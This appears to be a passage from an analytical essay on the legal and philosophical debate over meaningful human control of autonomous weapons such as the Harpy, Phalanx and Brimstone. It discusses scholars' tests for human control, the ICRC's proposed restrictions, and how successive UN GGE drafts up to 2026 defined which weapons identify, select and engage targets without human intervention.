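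Both statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough. The paper describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon also has to act on what it registers, for example by holding its fire if the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack.

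The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to destroy a mobile radar in open countryside, but would not attack it if that meant killing hospital patients. An hour later, the enemy drives the radar into a hospital car park and switches it on, and the Harpy dives. Tracking has failed, because the hospital gave the commander a decisive reason not to attack and the weapon would have dived whether or not the hospital was there. If the radar had stayed in the countryside, the commander would have got the result she wanted. But if the enemy could easily have moved it to the hospital, she would have been lucky,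 and the weapon would still have failed to track her reasons.

She could have avoided this without a more capable weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people can also satisfy the condition by arranging the environment so that hard cases don't arise, as a city might give self-driving cars their own lanes. For example, a Harpy doesn't need to be able to recognise hospitals if it searches only an empty stretch of sea.

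Whether the attack satisfies tracing depends on what people knew. Perhaps the engineers knew that the Harpy couldn't recognise a hospital, but regarded its use as the commander's business. The commander accepted responsibility for the attack, but was poorly trained and believed that the software would avoid hospitals. In that case, nobody both understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for the attack, so tracing fails as well. Better training would have fixed this. A commander who knew the weapon's limits and launched it anyway would satisfy tracing, and she would be to blame for the deaths.

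Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that an indiscriminate weapon still satisfies tracking if a commander knowingly uses it to make an unlawful attack, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. Oddly, the same strike on a hospital could therefore be under meaningful human control if the commander was callous but not if she was conscientious. This makes sense if the purpose is to decide whom to blame, but it is less helpful if the purpose is to protect the hospital. Both philosophers accept that control doesn't guarantee good conduct.

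They also do not specify whose reasons count, and allow that these might be a legislator's or a programmer's. A treaty could specify that the relevant reasons are those in the law of armed conflict. The callous attack would then fail the tracking condition, which seems a better result.

### Control that varies with the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) start from the three purposes they think human control has. In their view, no single rule about the operator's role can serve all three for every weapon.

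The person must first be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction or mistake from turning into an attack on civilians. Even a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average would make different ones, and a person might catch some of them. In tests designed to fool it, image recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches.

Control must also make the person an "accountability attractor", meaning that the conditions for criminal responsibility are in place before anything goes wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, by which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. She can rely on an order having this effect only if the battlefield resembles what she believes it to be. When a weapon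 searches a crowded and changing area for hours, she has little basis for thinking that it does, and she could later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

Finally, the person must be a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This is the most controversial of the three roles, because it would be required even for a weapon that never made a mistake. The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that a robot killing a combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she treats the decision to kill as only a check on whether the target is legitimate, which leaves out the value of the life at stake. Their answer has some force when the target is a soldier, but much less when it is an incoming missile.

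How much control these purposes require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which they numbered in 2019 in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* The table lists the levels and the uses for which they would allow each one in their 2021 article.

| Level | Who does what | Where it would be acceptable |
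|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere, as the default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that planners chose in advance; attacks on people in places without civilians, such as some deserts and the high seas |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Purely defensive systems that fire at objects |
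| L5 | Software selects and attacks within limits that people set beforehand | Almost nowhere |

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, states would have to agree on each exception to the default. The ICRC would instead ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others, a call it repeated in November 2026, according to Anews. The ICRC's rules would allow a new kind of autonomous weapon within limits if neither ban covered it, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal would bar it from selecting targets on its own until states agreed otherwise.

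A supervised Phalanx would be acceptable at L4, but the Harpy operates at L5 and would not be. The Brimstone, a British missile that can search for vehicles inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator, is a harder case. As with the HARM, the operator has to be fairly sure that a target is there. Amoroso and Tamburrini still consider human control incomplete, because the missile picks the vehicle. They report that an early version could work only in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had it modified to let a person choose the target with a laser. This suggests that campaigners aren't the only people concerned about such weapons, though the rules for one war don't show that the mode is unacceptable everywhere.

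The levels describe who does what but don't guarantee that a person does it well. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want weapons that give operators understandable information and reasons for each proposed target, and training that covers the weapon's likely failures. The larger difficulty is political, because under a strict default a few governments could block an exception for missile defences that navies have relied on for decades. Those navies would be reluctant to accept such a treaty.

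### Judgement, control and accountability

Governments have used several rival phrases for the human role. The US directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and the place. For example, a defensive system that shoots down drones in a high-threat environment may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition over a city, according to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

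Drafts in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons have instead referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Mako and Al-Thani, in March 2026 over 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind or one of meaningful human control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that existing law requires human judgement where it matters and that no fixed standard could suit every weapon.

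"Control" could require more than judgement. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding carefully, in good faith and on excellent information, to launch a Harpy, yet have no power over it a minute later. Article 36 argues that people also need some form of control, because otherwise they cannot act on their judgement.

But the GGE's phrase may not require control after launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, choosing the Harpy's search area might satisfy the GGE's standard, which would then differ little from the American one.

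The legal status of the phrase is just as uncertain. A November 2024 draft included a ban on using these weapons without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair later moved the concept from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move made it look more like a new obligation.

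The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory committee (UN transcript, 2026). In another UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that the references to control and judgement do not set a new legal standard or require constant direct control. States seem to have agreed more on the wording than on what it means.

The United Kingdom has put more weight on accountability. In 2018 it told the GGE that people would always control its weapons, which it said guaranteed human oversight and accountability for their use. Its 2022 defence AI strategy called it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the acknowledgement that a limit was needed, but complained that the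 policy lacked detail.

Naming an accountable person in advance gives that person a strong reason to learn how the weapon behaves. But a government can name an accountable officer for any weapon, including one whose behaviour the officer cannot predict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that it may be unfair to blame people who lacked the knowledge or opportunity to prevent a harm, and that courts may find such blame difficult to enforce. Accountability is therefore a poor substitute for control, because holding someone accountable partly depends on whether they had control.

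### Whether the standard is too vague

Ekelhof complains in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept" of meaningful human control "actually means in practice". Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are no better, because they also leave open how much control is enough. The group has called its own phrase a "placeholder" in *Evaluating human control*. This was a good answer in 2013, when the aim was to get governments talking, but it is less satisfying after 13 years. Article 36 had preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" partly because it was general rather than tied to context, but GGE drafts ended up with "context-appropriate".

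Precise definitions risk excluding weapons that are already accepted. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that commanders should have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, objects that armies have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. If most accepted weapons fail a test, it doesn't identify what is new about autonomous ones.

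Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposes that legal reviewers weigh three factors. The first is the time between the moment people can no longer abort or divert the weapon and the last moment it could strike. The second is geography, which includes the size of the area and what is in it, so a large stretch of open sea may score better than a few city blocks. The third is discernment, or how well the weapon identifies its proper target and the surrounding circumstances before it strikes. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors has to do very well on the rest.

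An anti-personnel mine scores poorly on both time and discernment. Cook concludes that it would probably fail unless soldiers laid it only where there were no civilians and removed it promptly. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, would score much higher. It flies at high altitude for a few minutes, over a range of about 100 kilometres, and pursues a target that the crew has designated. The ACTUV, a planned submarine-hunting vessel that might go for 90 days without human contact, falls in between. Cook suggests improving its score by making it check in regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its list of targets.

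Cook doesn't score the Harpy, but the test gives a plausible result for it. The Harpy's long search counts against it, and its narrow choice of targets counts partly in its favour. The result would probably depend on the size and location of the search area. A reviewer might accept a small area at sea and reject a large one that included a town. But the test has no pass mark, so two honest reviewers could disagree about many cases in between.

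Cook admits this, and expects critics to say that states will exploit the grey area. He replies that the law of armed conflict already depends on such judgements, for instance when commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and that courts routinely apply tests with several factors. This is reasonable up to a point, because a standard can settle clear cases even if it is vague about borderline ones. But the reviewers would usually work for the government that wants the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that countries may apply different criteria in their reviews, and Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that Britain did not publish its reviews.

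A more serious problem is that discernment is an ability of the machine, so on Cook's test better sensors can compensate for a longer flight or a larger area. Article 36 had warned in November 2013 that claims of more sophisticated sensors and programming could lead states to let weapons operate alone over ever wider areas for longer periods. A weapon with better sensors might well be safer, but it is odd to say that it is under more *human* control.

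None of the three factors measures what the user knows, either. A pilot could fire an AMRAAM at an unidentified dot on a radar screen, and the missile would still score well. According to *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre concluded that informed action is central to meaningful human control. Cook's test would probably be better with a fourth factor for the user's information and understanding of the weapon. The test would still be a matter of degree, but it would cover what Article 36 set out to protect.

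Some critics doubt that people can meet any serious version of the standard. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog gives three reasons: people have cognitive limits when they work with computers, the basis on which algorithms reach decisions creates difficulties, and autonomous systems may act too fast for a person to follow. These are serious worries about the weapons, but they don't show that the standard is wrong, because a weapon that nobody can meaningfully control would fail it.

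### Autonomous and under human control

People who start from the human role disagree about whether to include it in the definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2016 Article 36 suggested defining lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that operate with elements of autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control". Under this definition, a weapon with adequate human control is not a lethal autonomous weapon system. This focuses attention on the weapons that people worry about, but nobody could apply the definition before settling how much control is necessary. The same Harpy might also count as a lethal autonomous weapon system when used over a town but not when used over the sea.

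Amoroso and Tamburrini separate the question of whether a weapon is autonomous from the question of how much human control each use requires. They accept the US functional definition as a necessary condition for the kind of autonomy that matters. A Phalanx that fires at missiles while a trained crew supervises it is both autonomous and under adequate human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reached a similar conclusion about more advanced weapons in 2018. They thought that robots attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition. But they left open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control, given better technology, better training and the right restrictions on use. They also rejected the idea that a person must always make a decision close to the moment of attack.

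The UN drafts rely on the same distinction between intervention and control. In March 2026, the Indian news site ThePrint reported that the text under negotiation proposed context-appropriate human judgement and control to ensure that systems which "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention comply with the law. "Intervention" has to be the narrower word in these drafts, because if it meant the same as "control", the text would require human control over weapons that by definition have none. A commander who learns how a Harpy behaves, checks the area and chooses a quiet hour may exercise some control over the attack, even though she does not intervene after the launch.

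## The view that planning, programming and activation already count as human intervention

Some scholars and governments argue that people already control an autonomous weapon when they write its software, set its limits, choose where and when it will operate, and launch it. If all of this counts as intervention, almost no weapon acts "without human intervention".

### Software as a human decision

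The legal scholar Tim McFarland makes the argument most directly in *Autonomous weapon and human control* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog that does not represent ICRC policy. He explains that an autonomous weapon pairs a weapon with a specialised computer, which processes information from sensors, operators and sometimes other machines, then sends the weapon instructions. People wrote the computer's software and defined the decision process it follows. That process might differ from a soldier's and might include a procedure for learning, but the software still determines everything the weapon does, apart from malfunctions.

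McFarland concludes that an army deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon chooses between a decision that someone makes "live" during the attack and a decision process that someone defined earlier and a machine executes. On this view, using the weapon does not hand a decision from a person to a machine. The human decision may become more general, however. Users might still pick individual targets, or they might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software to apply them.

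The argument is stronger than it may first appear. Suppose a soldier sat at a screen with a printed copy of the Harpy's signal library and a strict order to fire at every signal that matched. Most people would say that the commander who gave the order had decided on the attacks, and the Harpy's software carries out much the same order. The comparison isn't perfect, because a soldier, unlike the software, might learn of a school beside the radar and refuse to fire.

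McFarland does not conclude that every autonomous weapon is acceptable. He defines meaningful human control as whatever human or technical measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. Some operations will need a person watching the weapon and others will not. He suggests that people who want a human present for other reasons, such as the dignity of those under attack, argue for that as a separate requirement rather than as a form of control.

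In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) defends a similar conclusion for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He argues that people can set limits on such a weapon's use and targets beforehand, so that it extends their will. He calls these weapons "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading".

Wood's example is an office thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the temperature to suit him. He can change its settings only early in the morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood holds that the thermostat was under his control all along, and that he failed in a duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

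This directly challenges Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to its user's moral reasons. By Wood's reasoning, the conscientious commander whose Harpy hits a radar in a hospital car park had control of the weapon and used it badly. That seems right if she should have foreseen that the enemy would move the radar there. It is much less convincing if she couldn't have foreseen it, because she then had neither the information nor the means to prevent the deaths.

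### Control shared across the targeting process

Ekelhof reaches a related position by studying how armed forces work, partly through interviews and conversations with over 50 practitioners. In her example, an F-16 pilot is sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain and probably never sees the target. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommended mix of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range and releases the bombs when the computer suggests it, without gathering intelligence on the target or analysing the law. On some urgent missions, a pilot may not know what type of target it is.

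Ekelhof thinks that an observer who considered only the pilot would underestimate the human control in this routine strike. Other people set the aims, developed the target, estimated the harm and imposed restrictions, some of them before anyone had chosen a weapon. She would therefore ask whether the armed forces as an organisation control the critical decisions, rather than whether the operator controls the weapon. She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

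This is a strong objection to any test that considers only the operator, but it doesn't show that earlier decisions are enough for an autonomous weapon. The F-16 pilot knew little about the compound, but other people had studied it. If the same staff plan a Harpy mission without knowing where the radars are, nobody in the organisation has studied the radar it hits, so it doesn't help that they share control.

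### How governments use the argument

The United States presented a legal version of this view to the UN expert group in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). Its premise is that the law of armed conflict imposes duties on combatants, not machines. Commands fulfil these duties as organisations, so not every individual has to perform every duty.

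The paper describes three ways for commanders to use autonomous functions to carry out their intentions. An operator who has found an enemy missile system can fire a missile that recognises the system's radar emissions and homes in on them. A commander can use software to help choose a target, as when a counter-battery radar calculates where incoming shells were fired from. A commander can also activate a weapon against targets that nobody knows about yet, such as an active protection system that destroys incoming projectiles.

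Targets that are unknown at activation are the difficult case. The United States argues that commanders can comply with the law if they intend to attack only military objectives, have a weapon that reliably hits only those, and judge beforehand that the risk to civilians is not excessive. It compares this with laying anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, which can be lawful even though nobody has a particular tank in mind. It also recommends precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. It adds that a new autonomous weapon might endanger fewer civilians than a minefield or artillery fire would.

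"Intent" means different things in these cases. The operator who fires at a missile system intends to destroy that system, while the commander who activates an active protection system intends to destroy anything that fits a description. The commander's intention is real, but it gives less assurance about what the weapon will hit. This hardly matters for incoming rockets, because little else resembles them, but it would matter a great deal for trucks, since military and civilian ones can look alike.

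The United States' own definition of autonomous weapons still covers the active protection system, which selects targets "without further intervention". The United States cites earlier human decisions to show that people can use such weapons lawfully. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that no weapon is autonomous.

Türkiye stated a shorter version of this view in September 2026, just before the GGE adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate understood one paragraph of the report to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. In the same statement, Türkiye rejected any requirement of constant direct control.

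Much of Türkiye's position is uncontroversial. The GGE's June 2026 draft already stated that human control need not be constant or direct, and almost nobody objects to autonomous navigation. But "mission parameters" could cover a small patch of sea for ten minutes or a whole province for a month, and Türkiye proposed no limit on area or duration. It also opposes a binding treaty and wanted to stay free to pursue military research and industry, so it had reasons to prefer a loose standard.

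### A description that fits every weapon

If programming and launching a weapon count as intervention, every weapon involves human intervention, even Article 36's imaginary weapon that could roam at will, because people would have written its software. A treaty on weapons that act without human intervention would cover no weapons. The GGE's June 2026 draft ruled out this reading. Sari reports that, under that text, a weapon could count as autonomous even if a human had programmed it or determined the characteristics of its potential targets.

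McFarland can answer part of this objection, because he claims that people control these weapons, not that they always control them well enough. In reply to a reader, he wrote that whether control is "meaningful" depends on the combined effect of live inputs, instructions in the software and any other measures. People would then control both a landmine and a closely supervised Phalanx, but to very different degrees. This makes his position coherent, but the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons then depends entirely on what counts as "meaningful" control.

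In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland also separates control from intervention. He uses "human intervention" for the direct acts of operating a weapon, such as assessing a potential target, aiming and pulling a trigger. He puts weapon reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets in a broader set of measures by which states control the use of force. So even though he regards software as a means of human control, he does not count writing it as intervention.

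In a position paper updated in March 2026, the ICRC accepts, as he does, that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack. They disagree about what that human has to know and be able to do.

### What programmers and commanders know

A programmer who writes a rule for matching radar signals doesn't know where or when somebody will use it. One reader of McFarland's 2018 post asked whether a programmer's design choices correspond to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective. Those choices usually can't, because the programmer doesn't know the object exists.

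Another reader asked how programmers could control a weapon that keeps learning after they finish. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what the weapon could learn and test that it stayed within the law. He left open whether lawyers would need to review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself.

A defender of the view could say that nobody relies on the programmer alone, because training connects the programmer's understanding of the weapon with the commander's understanding of the place. This is a good answer as long as the training works, but it requires the commander to know what the software will do in that particular place, however well the software was written.

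McFarland reached a similar conclusion in 2022. Humanitarian law does not specify how much human intervention an attack needs, but it imposes duties on people, so they must keep the practical ability to perform those duties. In his view, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to adjust that behaviour as circumstances change.

He treats the question of how much human intervention is enough as one of risk management. Armed forces already use some missiles and mines that nobody can redirect, and an autonomous weapon may reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely. The people responsible should watch for developments that raise the risk of a violation too far, and respond to them. The risks he mentions include complex software, the tendency of automated systems to fail in situations their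 developers did not prepare them for, and "runaway failure", which can occur when nobody can intervene.

This minimum is stricter than the claim that people have done all they need to do by launch. Operators cannot control a Harpy in flight, so they could meet the minimum only if the risk were low enough that nobody needed to control it, as might be true during a short search over empty sea.

### Changes between launch and strike

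However much the commander knows at launch, some of it may be out of date when the weapon strikes. Suppose friendly troops capture an enemy radar and leave it switched on while a Harpy is in the air. The Harpy may dive into the radar, because the signal still matches the library and doesn't reveal who is now operating the radar. Sari notes from the manufacturer's description that the Harpy does abort its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

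The law addresses such changes partly through the duty to verify targets in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, but Sari and the ICRC regard the duty as also part of customary law.

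An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian truck may qualify while it carries soldiers to the front and stop qualifying when they get out. "Feasible" means practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations, so attackers must try but need not guarantee the result.

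The rule does not specify how long before the strike they may make that effort. Boulanin and colleagues listed this among the questions states still needed to answer in 2021.

In its position paper, the ICRC argues that users must assess an attack before they launch the weapon, because only people may determine whether an attack is lawful and nobody intervenes after activation. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon. As a precedent, it cites the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

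The user must therefore make sure, before activation, that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a large area with people moving through it, so the ICRC wants strict limits on the weapons' targets and on where and for how long they are used. The weapons would operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Their targets would have to be military "by nature", such as radars, tanks and warships, because the status of these objects is less likely to change. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them, though some could instead have a self-destruct or similar mechanism. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC again asked states to restrict targets in this way.

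The United States had taken a different position on when an attack begins, stating in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an "attack". This would allow a commander to switch on a ship's defences without having to verify a target that does not yet exist. But it makes it harder to explain who "decides upon" the attack when it does begin, since by then the machine is acting on its own.

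### Verifying the object that the weapon strikes

Sari argues that users cannot fully perform the duty at activation, however well they prepare, because the duty concerns the actual object the weapon will strike. A user can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

He points out that the rule refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and that courts and military manuals apply it to particular targets. After the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, for example, an international tribunal looked for credible intelligence that supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that being on an approved target list is not enough, and that armed forces have to keep reassessing the target until they attack it.

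Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one people have classified, which he calls individuation. People who send a weapon to search for unknown targets cannot complete individuation before launch, because they have no particular object to confirm.

Sari compares two weapons to find out who performs each task. One works like the Harpy, and the other is based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that uses a camera and deep learning to recognise targets. Pilots normally assign a target to each SPICE-250 before releasing it, but he imagines a version that searches an area for both mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery without anyone knowing where they are.

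| Part of the duty | Weapon like the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects signals | People prepare several target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares the signal | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares learned visual features |
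| Classifying the target in law | People do this before launch | People do this before launch, unless the weapon alters its own profiles |
| Confirming the individual object | The weapon does this and strikes at once | The weapon may choose among several objects and track one until it strikes |

The first weapon does a fairly small share of the work because it recognises a radar by the same emission that defines the category of target, which leaves it little to interpret. The second weapon relies on visual features, which may be a poor guide to the facts that make an object a lawful target. It also has to keep following the right vehicle. If it adjusted its own profiles, it could change which objects count as targets, a decision that Sari's division of labour leaves to people.

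Other legal duties raise the same problem. Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can properly assess this without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it. He sees three ways to comply after activation. The weapon could send sensor data to a person for assessment, which would slow down the attack. It could make the assessment itself, although current AI cannot do this well enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected a risk to civilians or their property, which would make it far less useful.

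### The replies on each side

Sari thinks his argument presents the ICRC with a dilemma. If only people may make legal assessments, and they cannot complete one before the weapon finds its target, then no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC wants to ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

The alternative is to let machines perform part of the duty, and Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that prevents this. The article addresses people who plan or decide upon attacks, but it does not specify which tools they must use. The law also presumes that certain objects are civilian in cases of doubt, and a weapon could apply this presumption by not firing when a match is too uncertain.

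The ICRC could reasonably reply that it asks users to consider everything that could trigger a strike, not only the kind of object the weapon is meant to find. If the only possible triggers in an area of sea are enemy warships, and nothing else can arrive before the search ends, the user has in effect checked whichever ship the weapon hits. The ICRC could add that matching a signal is a technical task, which it allows machines to do, while a person judges whether the matching is reliable enough for the attack. It could also cite anti-tank mines, which soldiers may lawfully lay before any tank appears.

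Sari could answer that even a good forecast by such a user does not verify a target. He also doubts that technical tasks can be separated from legal ones, because a machine that determines whether an object fits a profile helps determine whether it is a lawful target. He seems to have the better reading of the text, which refers to the objectives that people will actually attack. But his reading counts against the view that planning and activation are enough, because verification still has to be finished after launch, and the Harpy does that itself.

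This dispute stems from a more basic one about the purpose of the law. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish between the view that the law regulates only the effects of an attack and the view that it also requires humans to make certain judgements. On the first view, any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Boulanin and colleagues found that existing law does not specify, in general, how much human involvement it requires.

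The disagreement makes little practical difference in an empty stretch of sea, where both sides could accept a well-tested weapon, but it matters much more where civilians live or travel. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of such places. Sari would let a machine perform all four verification tasks, provided it was accurate enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely harm to civilians. Even then, people would have to take part if they could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, other things being equal.

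The ICRC adds that attackers cannot excuse the lack of a check by saying that their weapon did not allow one. If they could feasibly use a different weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, and this would reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require them to use it.

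## Choosing a particular target or only a kind of target

Suppose a commander orders an attack on "tanks in this valley" and launches a loitering munition, which searches the valley, finds a tank and dives into it. The commander chose what kind of target to attack and where, but the munition's software selected the particular tank. Most official definitions depend on who selects the target, and both "the commander" and "the software" are defensible answers until someone defines "target".

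Choosing a target could mean picking out a particular object or only a class of objects, such as tanks. The wording of an order doesn't always show which the commander has in mind. If she has watched a lone tank through a drone's camera all morning, "tanks in this valley" refers to that tank. If nobody has looked into the valley for a week, the same words only describe the kind of thing she wants to destroy. Orders can also be more or less specific. She could order an attack on the tank by the bridge, the four tanks by the bridge, any tank in the valley or any military vehicle in the province, so a definition of human intervention has to state how specific the choice must be.

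The UN's expert group, the GGE, tried to draw this line in a single paragraph, which became paragraph 25 of the final report it adopted in September 2026. Nearly every change from one draft to the next moved some weapons into or out of the category.

### From "and/or" to "and"

The draft of 26 November 2024 covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. During 2025 the list shrank to "select and engage". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, brought back "identify" but not the "or", so a weapon now had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

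The changes are easier to compare as logic. Let I, S and E mean that the weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. The drafts then require:

- November 2024: (I or S) and E
- 2025: S and E
- December 2025: I and S and E

Any weapon that meets the December condition also meets the two earlier ones, but not the other way round. Each draft therefore covered either the same weapons as the previous one or only some of them. The table shows how this affects four ways of dividing the work.

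| Division of work | November 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon recognises tanks, picks one and attacks it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A person marks several vehicles as tanks; the weapon picks one and attacks it | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The weapon recognises tanks; a person picks one; the weapon attacks it | Covered, read literally | Not covered | Not covered |
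| A person recognises and picks a tank; the weapon steers itself to it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Read literally, the 2024 draft might have included a drone that points out tanks to an operator and attacks the one the operator picks, which few people would call autonomous. France was content to leave such weapons out. Its delegate explained that a system with autonomy in only one part of targeting falls outside the text and remains subject to existing law (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine-made transcript of the morning session on 31 August). In the same session, Norway's delegate called the move to a cumulative list "a big concession".

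### Two meanings of "identify"

How much Norway conceded depends on what "identify" means. It could mean making a target profile, which is deciding what sort of object the weapon should attack. People do this for the Harpy when they compile its library of radar signals, so in this sense the Harpy never identifies anything. The December list would then exclude the Harpy and nearly every other weapon in service, because people prepare the profiles for almost all of them. The category would include only weapons that work out their own profiles, such as one that learned during a battle that a certain make of van was carrying ammunition and began to attack such vans.

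"Identify" could also mean matching an object to a profile, which the Harpy tries to do with every signal it picks up. This meaning excludes far fewer weapons. It still excludes a missile that follows a pilot's laser spot on a vehicle, because the pilot recognised the vehicle, and a missile that flies to a set of coordinates without recognising anything there.

If identifying means matching an object to a target profile, the "and" makes little difference, since a machine can hardly pick out a tank in a valley without first recognising it. It excludes only weapons that choose among objects a person has already recognised. If identifying means making the profile, the "and" excludes almost all weapons.

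In September 2025, the ICRC worried that states could treat a weapon with a pre-set target profile as one whose targets people had already identified. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations spent the last day of that month's session on wording the ICRC had proposed for the critical functions, and that France was cautious about it. The question had taken up much of the week. Reaching Critical Will lists revised drafts of the section from 3 and 4 September and a note on the critical functions from 5 September by the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

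The December draft restored "identify" to the list and settled the matter by adding a sentence stating that a weapon does not leave the category just because a person has set the parameters of its targets. Identifying a target therefore cannot mean making a target profile, because people could then take any weapon out of the category by making one. Norway told the GGE that it could accept the longer list because of the added sentence.

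South Africa later proposed adding to the definition that a weapon must be able to "positively identify" its target, hoping that this would add certainty and help with accountability. But the definition would then have depended on how well a weapon identifies its targets. Norway objected that states should be more worried about a weapon that cannot identify its targets reliably, and that the definition ought to include it. This seems right. Reliable identification makes sense as a requirement for autonomous weapons, but making it part of the definition would exempt unreliable weapons from all the rules written for that category.

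### An exclusion for targets that people have determined

In March 2026 the chair suggested a sentence that would exclude a system from the category if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack choose the "specific target or targets" that it will engage. According to Brazil, the purpose was to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that needs no guidance from its crew after launch. Norway saw no need for this. It thought the category could safely include such missiles and close-in defensive guns, because they raise no particular concern about human control and the rules would hardly affect them.

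The draft of 5 June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select and engage a target" without intervention from a person "operating the system". A system stays in this category even if a person has designed, programmed or otherwise settled "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". But the draft excludes a system if the personnel responsible for the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

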